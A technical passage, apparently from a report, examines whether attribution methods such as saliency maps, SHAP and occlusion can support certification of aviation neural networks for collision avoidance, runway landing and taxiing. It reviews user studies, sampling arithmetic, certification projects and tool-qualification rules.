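An applicant can avoid choosing one baseline by averaging over many. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* uses a grid of 2,662,704 encounters, built from values that experts on the system considered important. Using all of them as baselines would take about 85 million network runs per explained encounter, which a modern graphics processor can complete in seconds for such a small network. However, the grid gives rare and common encounters equal weight, so the attribution shares would be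 relative to a mix of traffic that no aircraft actually meets.

A five-input attribution omits the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, the two inputs that determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. If the advice changes because the system switched networks, neither network's Shapley values can show this. An engineer can include both inputs by treating the whole set as one function with seven inputs, which raises the number of coalitions only to 128.

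ACAS Xu has so few inputs that engineers can use simpler and better tools than attribution heat maps. For example, they can hold the headings and speeds fixed, run the network for every combination of distance and angle on a fine grid, and colour each point by the advice. The plot shows where the advice changes and whether there are isolated patches of wrong advice, in units that a pilot would recognise. Engineers cannot plot the whole input of a landing network this way because it has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so they use heat maps for lack of a better tool.

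### Distant and parallel runways

When a runway is distant, it may be too narrow for a Grad-CAM map to resolve, and the network is often wrong. *YOLO-RWY* found that detection accuracy fell rapidly as distance and time to landing increased, because the runway occupied too few pixels. Maps from early in the approach therefore often explain incorrect outputs. A set of convincing maps is likely to come from the last part of the approach, where the network needs the least scrutiny.

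Enlarging the input image to get a finer map also changes the network's behaviour. The same study measured accuracy with average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the predicted boxes closely match the labelled runways. Doubling the width and height of the input images from 640 to 1,280 pixels, without retraining, raised the score on ordinary real photographs from 0.611 to 0.744. A map made at one image size is therefore not evidence about a system that uses the other in flight.

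Many landing systems also divide the work into stages. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes one in which the first network finds the runway and crops the frame to it, the second locates features such as the corners in the crop, and a final stage calculates the aircraft's position. If the first network cuts off one side of the runway, the second must estimate where the missing corners are. Its heat map covers only the crop, so a reviewer would see highlights on the remaining edge line and no sign of what is missing. Occlusion can be applied to the whole chain, because it only compares the calculated position before and after part of the original frame is hidden. Gradient methods usually cannot be, because standard software does not differentiate the cropping step.

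Parallel runways can make a heat map misleading. If the aircraft has clearance to land on the left runway and the network reports the corners of the right one, a good attribution method will highlight the right runway's edge lines and threshold. The map would be faithful but would look just like the map of a correct answer. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) relies on checks outside the network to determine whether the runway is the expected one.

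The original LARD images are little help with this problem because each has only one labelled runway, and the pictures in *YOLO-RWY* come from a detector limited to one runway per frame. *LARD 2.0* includes airports with several runways. An engineer could retouch the neighbouring runway out of a frame showing more than one and measure how far the reported corners move, to test whether that runway had shifted them towards it.

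### Simulated training images

Developers cannot photograph enough real approaches in all conditions, so they train largely on simulated ones. The detector in *YOLO-RWY* was initially trained only on synthetic images. Its average precision was 0.760 on synthetic test images, 0.611 on ordinary real ones and 0.413 on difficult real ones. After further training that included ordinary real photographs, its average precision on the difficult images rose to about 0.58.

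Synthetic frames may be cleaner and sharper than camera images, and these differences are spread over the whole frame. Attribution methods did worst on this kind of cue in the experiments with planted faults, where none revealed a blurred background. A developer who computes maps only on synthetic frames learns even less, because the network may rely on edge lines in those frames and on something else in a real photograph, where haze has weakened the lines. LARD images come mostly from large and medium-sized airports with standard markings, so maps that highlight the markings don't show what the network would use on a small airfield with worn paint.

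Simulation solves a problem that affects every masking method. To test whether a network depends on the approach lights in a photograph, an engineer must cover or retouch the lights, and the network may react to the alteration itself. With a simulator that controls the lights, the engineer can render the same frame with them off. The result looks like any other image from that simulator, so a change in the corners the network reports must come from the lights and whatever they illuminate.

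### Sequences of frames

An attribution explains a single frame, but a landing aircraft acts on hundreds. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* describes a system in which a conventional program tracks the runway corners from frame to frame and checks that they are geometrically consistent. The program can tolerate a single error. Ten similar errors in a row are more dangerous because they look like a real movement of the runway, and a reviewer who sees one attribution map at a time cannot tell an isolated error from the first of a series.

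A single approach also produces too many maps for a person to study. At 70 metres per second, an approach from three nautical miles lasts about 79 seconds. With ten frames per second and one map for each of eight coordinates per frame, that makes more than 6,000 maps. People can review only a selection of them, and the applicant has to justify how it chose the frames.

Taxiing adds feedback, since each steering command changes what the camera sees next. In the simulation used for *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and takes one picture per second. A slightly wrong estimate can lead the aircraft to a position where the next estimate is worse. The attribution map for each picture may still look sensible, because the failure comes from errors building on each other.

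### Errors of a few pixels

Landing requires precise coordinates, and a small error in pixels can be large on the ground. With the 45-metre runway and 1,024-pixel image from the earlier example, a system that judged its distance only from the runway's apparent width would calculate

distance in metres ≈ 887 × 45 / width in pixels

At three nautical miles, or 5,556 metres, the runway is 7.2 pixels wide. If the network places one corner one pixel too far out, the width becomes 8.2 pixels and the calculated distance about 4,880 metres, an error of almost 700 metres. At one nautical mile, the same mistake causes an error of about 80 metres. A real system would use more than the width and combine many frames, but the example shows how much one pixel can matter, and a heat map with cells 16 pixels wide cannot show a shift that small.

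A finer map would not help if the error is constant. Suppose one network reports the column of a runway corner correctly as f(x), and another always reports f(x) + 5. The gradients of the two are identical. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all work with differences between outputs, in which the 5 cancels:

(f(x) + 5) − (f(x′) + 5) = f(x) − f(x′)

LIME puts the 5-pixel offset into its intercept, which the heat map does not show, and Grad-CAM uses only gradients and activations, which the offset does not change. Every method therefore produces the same map for both networks, and would do so even if the offset were 50 pixels.

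*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A network that always misjudged the aircraft's sideways position by 2 metres would steer it outside that limit, but its saliency maps would be identical to those of a perfect network. Ordinary accuracy tests can detect the offset because they compare the network's estimates with the aircraft's measured position.

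## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Unlike an accuracy test, which compares numbers, a saliency map counts as evidence only once someone at the authority has read it. Researchers have often tested what readers gain from such maps, mostly with members of the public recruited online. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 of these studies. Of the 47 that compared people with and without maps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm, with many finding more than one of these under different conditions. The task people used the maps for mattered more than the choice of attribution method, which made surprisingly little difference.

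### Judging whether an answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject the label a classifier had given a photograph. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a masking method. Others saw three similar training images of the predicted class, or a map from a program that marks conspicuous objects without using the classifier.

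On unaltered ImageNet photographs, an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence made the right decision in 80.79 per cent of cases. People shown only the confidence score reached 84.79 per cent, and the best heat-map group reached 88.77 per cent. But people whose maps were made without using the classifier also beat the rule by at least 6 points, so the improvement doesn't show that participants had learned how the classifier worked. On dog breeds, which few participants could tell apart, people with scores or heat maps did worse than the rule. In a harder set that included images altered to fool the classifier, Extremal Perturbation maps lowered accuracy on dogs from 61.71 to 56.67 per cent.

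Expertise did not obviously help when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68 per cent and the six who used similar training images averaged 77 per cent, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how readily people believe a wrong answer that comes with an explanation. It ran 19 studies with 50 participants each and hid the class names, so people had to rely on the explanations. Participants shown Grad-CAM maps for a bird classifier believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. For everyday objects, participants believed 55.2 per cent of the wrong predictions.

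A reader who is this easily convinced adds almost no information. If 90 per cent of a network's answers are correct, and a reader finds the map for one of them convincing, the chance that the answer is correct rises only to

0.9 × 0.724 / (0.9 × 0.724 + 0.1 × 0.672) ≈ 0.907

In a second task, participants saw four candidate answers for the same bird, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct one. They did so in 71.2 per cent of cases when the classifier had been right, but in only 26.4 per cent when it had been wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales, but its objections mainly concern explanations that compare an image with stored examples.

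A certifier has to judge whether a network's correct answers have a sound basis, and most of these participants had no such task. Certifiers rarely need a map to find wrong answers, because the true positions of the runway corners are on record. The participants' readiness to believe is still a warning. If people can accept a misidentified bird because of a map, a certifier could also accept an unsound basis for a correct answer.

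### Predicting what the network will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) set a task closer to a certifier's. Their 1,150 participants studied a classifier's answers to images, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers to new images without maps. Each person completed three rounds of five training images and seven test images.

The researchers used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another distinguished two families of leaves that a layperson cannot easily tell apart, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half the images were ones the classifier got wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

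| Map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Conspicuous areas, ignoring the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad helped with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show people which part of an image a network uses, but not what it detects there. Snow and grass look different, so knowing the location is enough for the huskies and wolves. The maps for both kinds of fox highlighted similar-looking areas, and readers could not tell which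 detail had determined the decision.

On this account, a map could help a reviewer notice that a landing network uses the approach lights instead of the runway. It would help much less if the network confused the painted threshold with a nearby marking and so misplaced a runway corner, since the highlights would fall on white paint either way.

In the same experiment, methods with better deletion scores did not help people more, and may even have helped them less. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found correlations of only −0.12 to 0.22 between people's accuracy and a map's overlap with the labelled object. Applicants therefore cannot use a good automatic score in place of a test with readers.

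### Data scientists and Shapley displays

For a collision avoidance network, a reviewer would probably see a bar chart of SHAP values instead of a heat map. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use such displays on census data about income. Five worked with SHAP and six with a simpler type of model whose parts can be plotted directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

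On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. Four noticed the problem with age. Another saw the jump, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the plot showed it. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw displays with rearranged labels, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real displays, but they were about as willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicion. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as closer to ready than not. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. People with more experience read the displays better and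 were more reluctant to deploy the model, which is somewhat reassuring if certifiers are properly trained.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The study compared a display without explanations to eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they represent an absent feature. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. For a certification authority, this is worse than no effect, because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask for another test.

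Asking readers whether they like an explanation can't reveal whether it helps them predict the model's answers. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), people predicted a detector's answers 13.12 per cent worse after seeing LIME explanations, yet rated LIME the most useful of three methods. Many developers still rely on such ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) included a task asking participants which heat map was clearest and most accurate. These answers measure plausibility. *Playing the Network Backward* warns that sharper maps may create unwarranted confidence in a brittle classifier, and calls its own method an analysis tool rather than a "deployment certificate".

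### Tasks where maps made people more accurate

The clearest practical gain comes from factory inspection. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a study in which heat maps raised inspectors' detection rate for defects on circuit boards from 82.0 to 93.0 per cent without slowing them down. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on defective and sound boards, rose from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which implies that the inspectors also rejected fewer sound boards.

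An inspector can compare the highlighted component with the board's expected layout, so the map only has to direct attention to the right place. With a saliency map over a runway, the picture doesn't show whether the network used the highlighted paint, so the reviewer has to change the paint and run the network again to find out.

Explanations also need to contain something the reader does not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments on text. Explanations helped people recognise deceptive writing, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations added hardly any information that people could not already see. An attribution map that highlights a clearly visible runway probably has the same weakness.

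Müller found the most consistent benefits in the search for bugs and biases, the second of EASA's three goals. In tasks about the network's behaviour, the maps usually helped when the network's answer was wrong, and often had no effect or did harm when it was right. This supports using maps for debugging, but is less encouraging for a certification file, where nearly all the answers will be right. Müller also reports that even in debugging, AI experts sometimes focused on an apparent problem after a few examples and stopped looking for others.

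Readers may do better if they can experiment. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), people wore or held an augmented-reality display that laid a detector's heat map over the objects around them. One participant used it to find things on a cluttered desk that the detector might mistake for a remote control. Another reported having "my thoughts confirmed". People can feel this way even when they are wrong, which is a reason to measure what they find as well as how they feel.

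### Aviation professionals and regulators

No published experiment appears to have tested whether attribution maps help certification staff tell a sound network from a faulty one. Of the studies Müller reviewed, at least 62 per cent included laypeople, 6 per cent included AI experts and 9 per cent included experts in the subject of the images. Those subject experts mostly read medical scans, and the maps usually did not improve their diagnoses.

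*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) is the closest aviation study, though it concerns operational use. Air traffic controllers assessed software agents that issue clearances, using a display of the aircraft relevant to each decision. They checked whether the agent had identified the right aircraft and whether its plan suited those aircraft, and they often judged that it fell short of good controlling. Controllers have a professional standard for both judgements, but there is no equivalent standard for how a runway network should distribute its attribution over a frame.

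*The explanation dialogues* (2025) provides the closest evidence on readers concerned with regulation. It consulted experts on explanations under the GDPR, the European data protection law. One expert called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me", and two thought such explanations might mislead. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists regulators and accident investigators among the people who need explanations, and calls for empirical research into why each group wants them. It also warns that presenting an explanation as more rigorous than it is leads to unjustified trust.

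Researchers could feasibly train several runway networks, plant a spurious cue in half of them, and ask certifiers to accept or reject each network with and without attribution maps. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of how drone operators respond to security warnings, records each person's decision before and after the explanation. This makes it possible to count how often someone abandons a correct judgement for wrong advice, and the same measure would suit the experiment with certifiers.

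### How many maps a reviewer has to inspect

Even an expert reader can find a spurious cue only if it affects one of the maps under review. Eight of the 11 data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed recognised that explanations for 20 errors were too few to show how to improve a model. For a landing network, the number needed depends on the share p of approaches in which the cue matters and the probability r that a map of such an approach reveals it. If a reviewer inspects one map from each of n randomly chosen approaches,

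chance of finding the cue = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

If the cue matters in 0.1 per cent of approaches and the map always reveals it, a reviewer who inspects 100 maps has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 3,000 maps, or about 6,000 if the map reveals the cue only half the time. If the reviewer also overlooks half of the cues that the maps reveal, the number rises to about 12,000, or 200 hours of work at one minute per map.

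These maps must come from separate landing approaches, because the thousands of maps from a single approach all show the same runway in similar light and together count as little more than one independent sample.

By the same formula, if 100 random maps reveal nothing, an authority can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the cue matters in less than about 3 per cent of approaches, or 6 per cent if the maps reveal the cue only half the time it matters. This is weak evidence that the network has no unintended behaviours. False alarms also add to the work. A reviewer who wrongly suspects a cue in 5 per cent of harmless maps will raise about 150 false alarms in 3,000 maps, alongside about three real cases.

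Reviewing failures first considerably improves the odds of finding the cue. Suppose the cue matters in 0.1 per cent of approaches, and the network misplaces the runway in half of those but in only 1 per cent of approaches overall. The cue is then involved in 5 per cent of the failures. If the maps always reveal it, reviewing 59 maps of failures gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Collecting 59 failures takes about 5,900 approaches, but a computer can simulate these and compare the reported corners with the true ones, so a person needs to review only the 59 maps.

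Choosing rare conditions works in the same way. If all the affected approaches are on wet runways at night, and such approaches make up 2 per cent of the total, the cue again matters in 5 per cent of the selected cases. But this depends on guessing the condition correctly. If the cue matters only in morning haze, maps from wet nights will not reveal it, however many are examined.

Maps selected from failures do not represent normal operation. A reviewer who finds the cue in 5 per cent of the failures cannot conclude that it matters in 5 per cent of approaches. Multiplying by the failure rate of 1 per cent gives 0.05 per cent, which is half the true figure of 0.1 per cent, because the sample leaves out every approach in which the network relied on the cue and got the right answer.

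Nguyen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by sorting their unaltered photographs into six groups, according to whether the classifier was right and how hard the case was. They drew 50 images from each group, then weighted the results by how common each group was in the full dataset. An applicant could do the same:

estimated share = Σ (group's share of all approaches) × (share of its maps that show the cue)

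The weighting removes the distortion but leaves the estimate very uncertain. If correct landings make up 99 per cent of approaches and the reviewer reads the maps from 50 of them, a single map that shows the cue raises the estimate by about 2 percentage points. If none of the 50 shows it, the cue could still matter in almost 6 per cent of correct landings. About 50 well-chosen failures can be enough to discover a cue, but showing that it is rare takes thousands of maps from ordinary approaches.

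## What certification projects and assurance documents have done with attribution

Certification files rarely become public, so the public record consists mostly of research sponsored by authorities and worked examples from suppliers and universities. Some of the engineers involved used attribution to study a network's behaviour, but they based the safety argument on other evidence.

### CoDANN II and the aircraft detector

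EASA refers applicants to CoDANN II, a 2021 report from its joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software. The report's main example is a network that searches images for other aircraft and returns boxes with confidence scores. A conventional program then links the boxes into tracks.

Cima and colleagues separate global explanations, which cover a whole system, from explanations of a single output, and argue that learning assurance already provides the global kind. A reader who knows the data, the training process and the statistical argument for generalisation can understand why the detector should perform as required, even though nobody can interpret its weights. They consider this a stronger global explanation than any available for complex human decisions.

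A statistical guarantee is an explanation only in a loose sense. An authority can learn from it how often the detector will err in its declared domain, but not which parts of an image the detector responds to. The guarantee also depends on the developer having described the domain correctly. Cima and colleagues acknowledge this, and they list checking that description as one of two main uses for explanation methods, along with informing pilots.

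They illustrate the problem with a piece of folklore about a tank detector that relied only on the time of day. Tanks should have appeared in half of the training images from each hour at which the system was meant to work, but they did not. An engineer could have found this fault by counting images, but only after thinking to list the time of day as a condition. Attribution does not require such a list, but daylight affects the whole image, and heat maps did worst on diffuse cues of this kind in the experiments with planted faults.

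Daedalean's detector once misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor rests on a part shaped much like a cone. Cima and colleagues suggest that visualising the network's activations could have helped explain the error. The problem was already evident from the false detection, so the explanation would have added a likely cause and perhaps a list of images to collect.

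They also compare explanation methods to classical testing. The examiner starts from the hypothesis that the network uses its data in a way that does not match operational conditions, and gathers evidence until they can reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but the examiner must know how often a faulty network would produce a reassuring attribution map. Suppose a sound detector does so in 90 per cent of frames and a faulty one in 80 per cent. Each reassuring map then raises the odds that the detector is sound by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Ten independent reassuring maps would raise them by a factor of about 3.2, far too little to reject the hypothesis.

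### Requirements for saliency maps in traffic detection

Cima and colleagues cite the 2018 randomisation tests, which guided backpropagation failed, and warn that explanation methods can give a "false sense of confidence". They therefore want developers to set requirements before choosing a technique, and suggest four for traffic detection:

- the maps of a trained network differ from those of an untrained one;
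- the maps change when the training data are randomised;
- the method makes no use of the true answer, openly or implicitly;
- the maps have suitable properties on the development data, such as being brightest around the objects and faintest elsewhere.

The last requirement confuses the quality of the map with the quality of the network. If a detector finds helicopters by the blue sky around them, a faithful map of that detector would fail the requirement. A company that used this requirement to choose between methods would tend to keep whichever one made its network look best. The requirement makes sense only for judging the network, with a method whose faithfulness the company has established in some other way.

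What an explanation should achieve also depends on whether the detector was right:

| Detector's answer | Purpose of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Aircraft correctly detected | Confirm that the aircraft triggered the detection, and not its surroundings |
| Detection where there is no aircraft | Find what triggered it, and whether the error is systematic |
| Aircraft missed | Understand why |
| Correctly no detection | Show where confidence came closest to the threshold, or find similar cases |

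Missed aircraft matter most because the project's hazard assessment rates an unannounced loss of traffic detection, when another aircraft poses a threat, as hazardous if the system advises a pilot and catastrophic if the aircraft flies itself. Many attribution methods explain a detection, but a missed aircraft produces no bounding box to explain. Cima and colleagues consider explaining missed aircraft the harder problem. An engineer can still explain the low confidence score at the aircraft's location, but needs labels to know where to look, and those labels aren't available in flight.

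One proposal is to show pilots an enlarged piece of the camera image, which is simpler than a heat map and lets them check whether the detected object is an aircraft.

### Blurred runways in a landing report for the FAA

One of the few published attribution studies of a landing network comes from a 2020–2021 project by Daedalean and the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which one network finds the runway and a second examines a 128-by-128-pixel crop. The second network outputs six numbers for the runway's geometry in the image, and conventional software converts them into the aircraft's position.

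Nothing in the training forces the network to use only the runway. It could also use the approach-angle lights beside the runway, other lines parallel to it, or the horizon. Balduzzi and his co-authors wanted to know whether the network relied on neighbouring runways, unrelated objects or markings specific to certain airfields. They included this analysis in learning process verification, the step in which developers evaluate the trained model.

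Their first technique was a form of occlusion. They moved a blurred square of 8 by 8 pixels over the crop, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, and computed for each one

change = position estimated from the original crop − position estimated from the blurred crop

They drew separate maps for glide slope, sideways deviation, distance and altitude. Explaining the aircraft's position gives every value a unit that matters for safety. They blurred the square instead of blacking it out because a black patch would look less like the training images. But the published maps show only relative importance, so a reader cannot tell whether a red area stands for an error of one metre or a hundred.

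Balduzzi and colleagues found that on approaches to three runways, in the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Florida, the network responded most to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon, and not to other areas. But they note in the caption for the Swiss approach, to Buochs, that as the aircraft came closer, the runway corners became less important and the surroundings more important, especially for glide slope, distance and altitude.

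The horizon is a geometrically valid cue because the edges of a level runway appear to converge on it. But it may be unreliable, since haze can hide it and a mountain ridge can appear in its place. The finding is therefore a reason to test the network on approaches without a visible horizon.

For their second technique, they blurred either the whole crop, only the runway or only the background, and tracked the position errors through each approach. Blurring the runway nearly always caused much larger errors than blurring the background, as it should. They marked four intervals for further examination, but the saliency analysis does not explain them. The longest, in the glide-slope errors of the Florida approach, lasts 20 of the 58 seconds shown.

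Three approaches are also a very small sample. Even if an examiner had chosen them at random and found nothing suspicious, the examiner could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that a spurious cue matters in fewer than about 63 per cent of approaches.

Ordinary error statistics revealed more specific faults in the same network. On runways that were not in the training data, the errors varied more and their medians were off centre. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways and needed further development. A heat map would be unlikely to show this memorisation, because it would highlight the runway whether the network was measuring the edges or recognising the airfield.

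The statistics also showed a slight vertical bias on images from ordinary approaches. The aircraft that collected these images usually flew with its wings level, while the training process had rotated images at random. The hazard analysis then builds on data requirements, generalisation, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and filtering over time. The saliency study is an additional check on the data requirements and generalisation.

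### A sign classifier with two networks

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) presents a worked case for a network that reads airport signs. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel had argued earlier, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, that a version which only informs the pilot could meet assurance level D. The 2023 version needs level C because it can warn the crew or brake automatically, for example when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

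Level C adds 23 objectives to the analysis. Dmitriev and colleagues met 14 directly, mainly through peer review and testing, and covered four by testing the network model instead of the final executable code. They used the system's architecture to justify the other five, which included tracing the network's low-level requirements to higher ones and achieving test coverage of those requirements.

Engineers hope that attribution can help fill this gap in traceability. Dmitriev and colleagues list explainability among the incompatibilities between machine learning and current standards, but their compliance table contains no attribution method. They rely instead on a second network and a monitor. The monitor suppresses the output if the two networks classify the sign differently, or if their bounding boxes overlap by less than 32 per cent of the total area they cover. The team chose this threshold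 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time.

The monitor helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each network is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 per cent of cases. But if half of each network's errors come from a cue that misleads both in the same way, they give the same wrong answer, which the monitor doesn't catch, in at least 0.5 per cent of cases. That is at least 50 times as often.

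To prevent this, the researchers used different network designs, programming languages, flight simulators and developers. But both networks have the same data requirements, which list three American airports, so a cue common to those airports could affect both. Engineers could look for such a cue with little effort by comparing the two networks' attribution maps for the same sign. They would then have to remove the suspected cue from the images and see whether both networks' answers changed.

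### A runway alignment system under Overarching Properties

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which the FAA published in July, examines a hypothetical system at the highest assurance level. The system uses camera images to align the aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Its network, like the smallest taxiing network described earlier, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels.

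They use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. An applicant must show three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour;
- Correctness: the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions;
- Innocuity: no part of the implementation beyond what the defined behaviour requires has an unacceptable impact.

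Innocuity comes close to EASA's goal of showing the absence of unintended behaviours. Paul and colleagues note that it is not always possible to identify the parts of a neural network that no requirement calls for, so they do not try to explain its inner workings. They ask the applicant to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, including a wrong answer to a normal image, and to mitigate each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output.

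In their example, three cameras feed three perception units, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But the study describes only one trained model for these units, and three copies of the same network could all follow the same spurious cue and agree, which would hide the fault. The researchers call the redundancy a simple notional example and admit that it is hard to prove that anyone has identified all possible failure conditions for systems in real environments.

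An applicant could try to use attribution here, since the approach doesn't prescribe a method for supporting a premise. But the text mentions no attribution method, and Paul and colleagues leave open whether the arguments can "incorporate some degree of design explainability". Ordinary testing revealed the weakness they report, which is higher error on night images. The model's average squared error, summed over both outputs, was about 15.7 on those images and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other three conditions.

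### EASA's research on means of compliance

EASA commissioned the two-year MLEAP project to find practical methods for meeting its learning assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. *MLEAP*, the executive summary by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues (May 2024), divides the work into three tasks: assessing whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises, and whether it stays robust under disturbances. The test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for aircraft damage, and ACAS Xu.

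None of the three tasks is devoted to explanation, but explanation could be used in the work on data. Belkacem and colleagues recommend using the trained model as feedback for improving the dataset and reducing bias, much as CoDANN II proposes. They also found that no single method or tool was enough to judge whether a dataset was complete and representative, and that experts had to analyze the results rigorously. An attribution map that led developers to collect images of unlit runways would be one of several sources of ideas in such a process.

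### When an attribution tool needs qualification

Engineers build and verify avionics with software tools that can contain errors. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, explains that under DO-178C a tool needs qualification if an applicant uses it to achieve an objective and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 sets out how to qualify it. According to TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, the aim is to keep the risk that a tool error affects safety acceptably low. The risk may be low because errors are unlikely, another step would detect them, or they cannot affect safety-critical behaviour.

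The tool's use and the assurance level of the airborne software together determine one of five tool qualification levels, of which level 1 is the strictest:

| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software, and it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It could miss an error, and the applicant uses its results to reduce other verification or development work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
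| It could miss an error, but the applicant reduces no other work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an engineer uses an attribution tool to look for faults, and a map highlights the approach lights. The engineer renders the same frames with the lights off and finds that the runway corners the network reports jump. The developer then collects images of unlit runways, retrains the network and repeats all the planned tests. The rendered frames would have exposed a wrong map, and the planned tests would have gone ahead even if the tool had missed the lights. The tool needs no qualification because the applicant bases no claim on the map.

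An applicant might instead review thousands of maps, see no sign that the network depends on the lights, and therefore omit the tests on unlit runways. No later step would then catch a fault that the tool missed. The second row of the table covers this use and requires qualification level 5 for a network at assurance level C. If the applicant kept the tests but claimed credit for the maps alone, the third row would apply, also with level 5. These rules were written for the objectives in DO-178C, so an authority would first have to extend them to learning assurance.

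Level 5 is the least demanding. The applicant states what the tool must do in operation and shows that it does so. Writing that statement is the hard part for an attribution tool. A requirement to calculate gradients to six decimal places is easy to test but has no bearing on spurious cues. To support a claim that the network uses no spurious cues, the tool would need a requirement such as revealing every cue whose removal moves a reported corner by more than two pixels.

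A company could test whether the tool meets this requirement by training networks with planted cues. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool reveals at least 90 per cent of such cues, the tool would have to reveal all of 29 randomly chosen cues, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Each cue would need its own trained network, and the result would apply only to cues of the same kind, so a tool that revealed 29 compact, visible cues could still miss haze. Qualification would also cover only the software, not how a person reads the maps.

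Occlusion avoids much of this. If the applicant reports that removing the lights moves a predicted corner by 0.4 pixels, a second engineer can edit the same frame, run the network again and check the number. The tool needs no qualification because someone verifies its output. As with any other test, the result applies only to the frames and changes the engineers tried.

Dmitriev and colleagues plan to qualify tools for data traceability, such as one that links each image to the data requirements it fulfils. A tester can look up whether an image was meant to show Boston in fog, but there is no such record of what a network relied on. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), a proposal for level D systems, cites work by Dmitriev and others on the limitations of DO-330 and bases its own scheme on scored test cases.

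### Purposes, debugging and interpretable models

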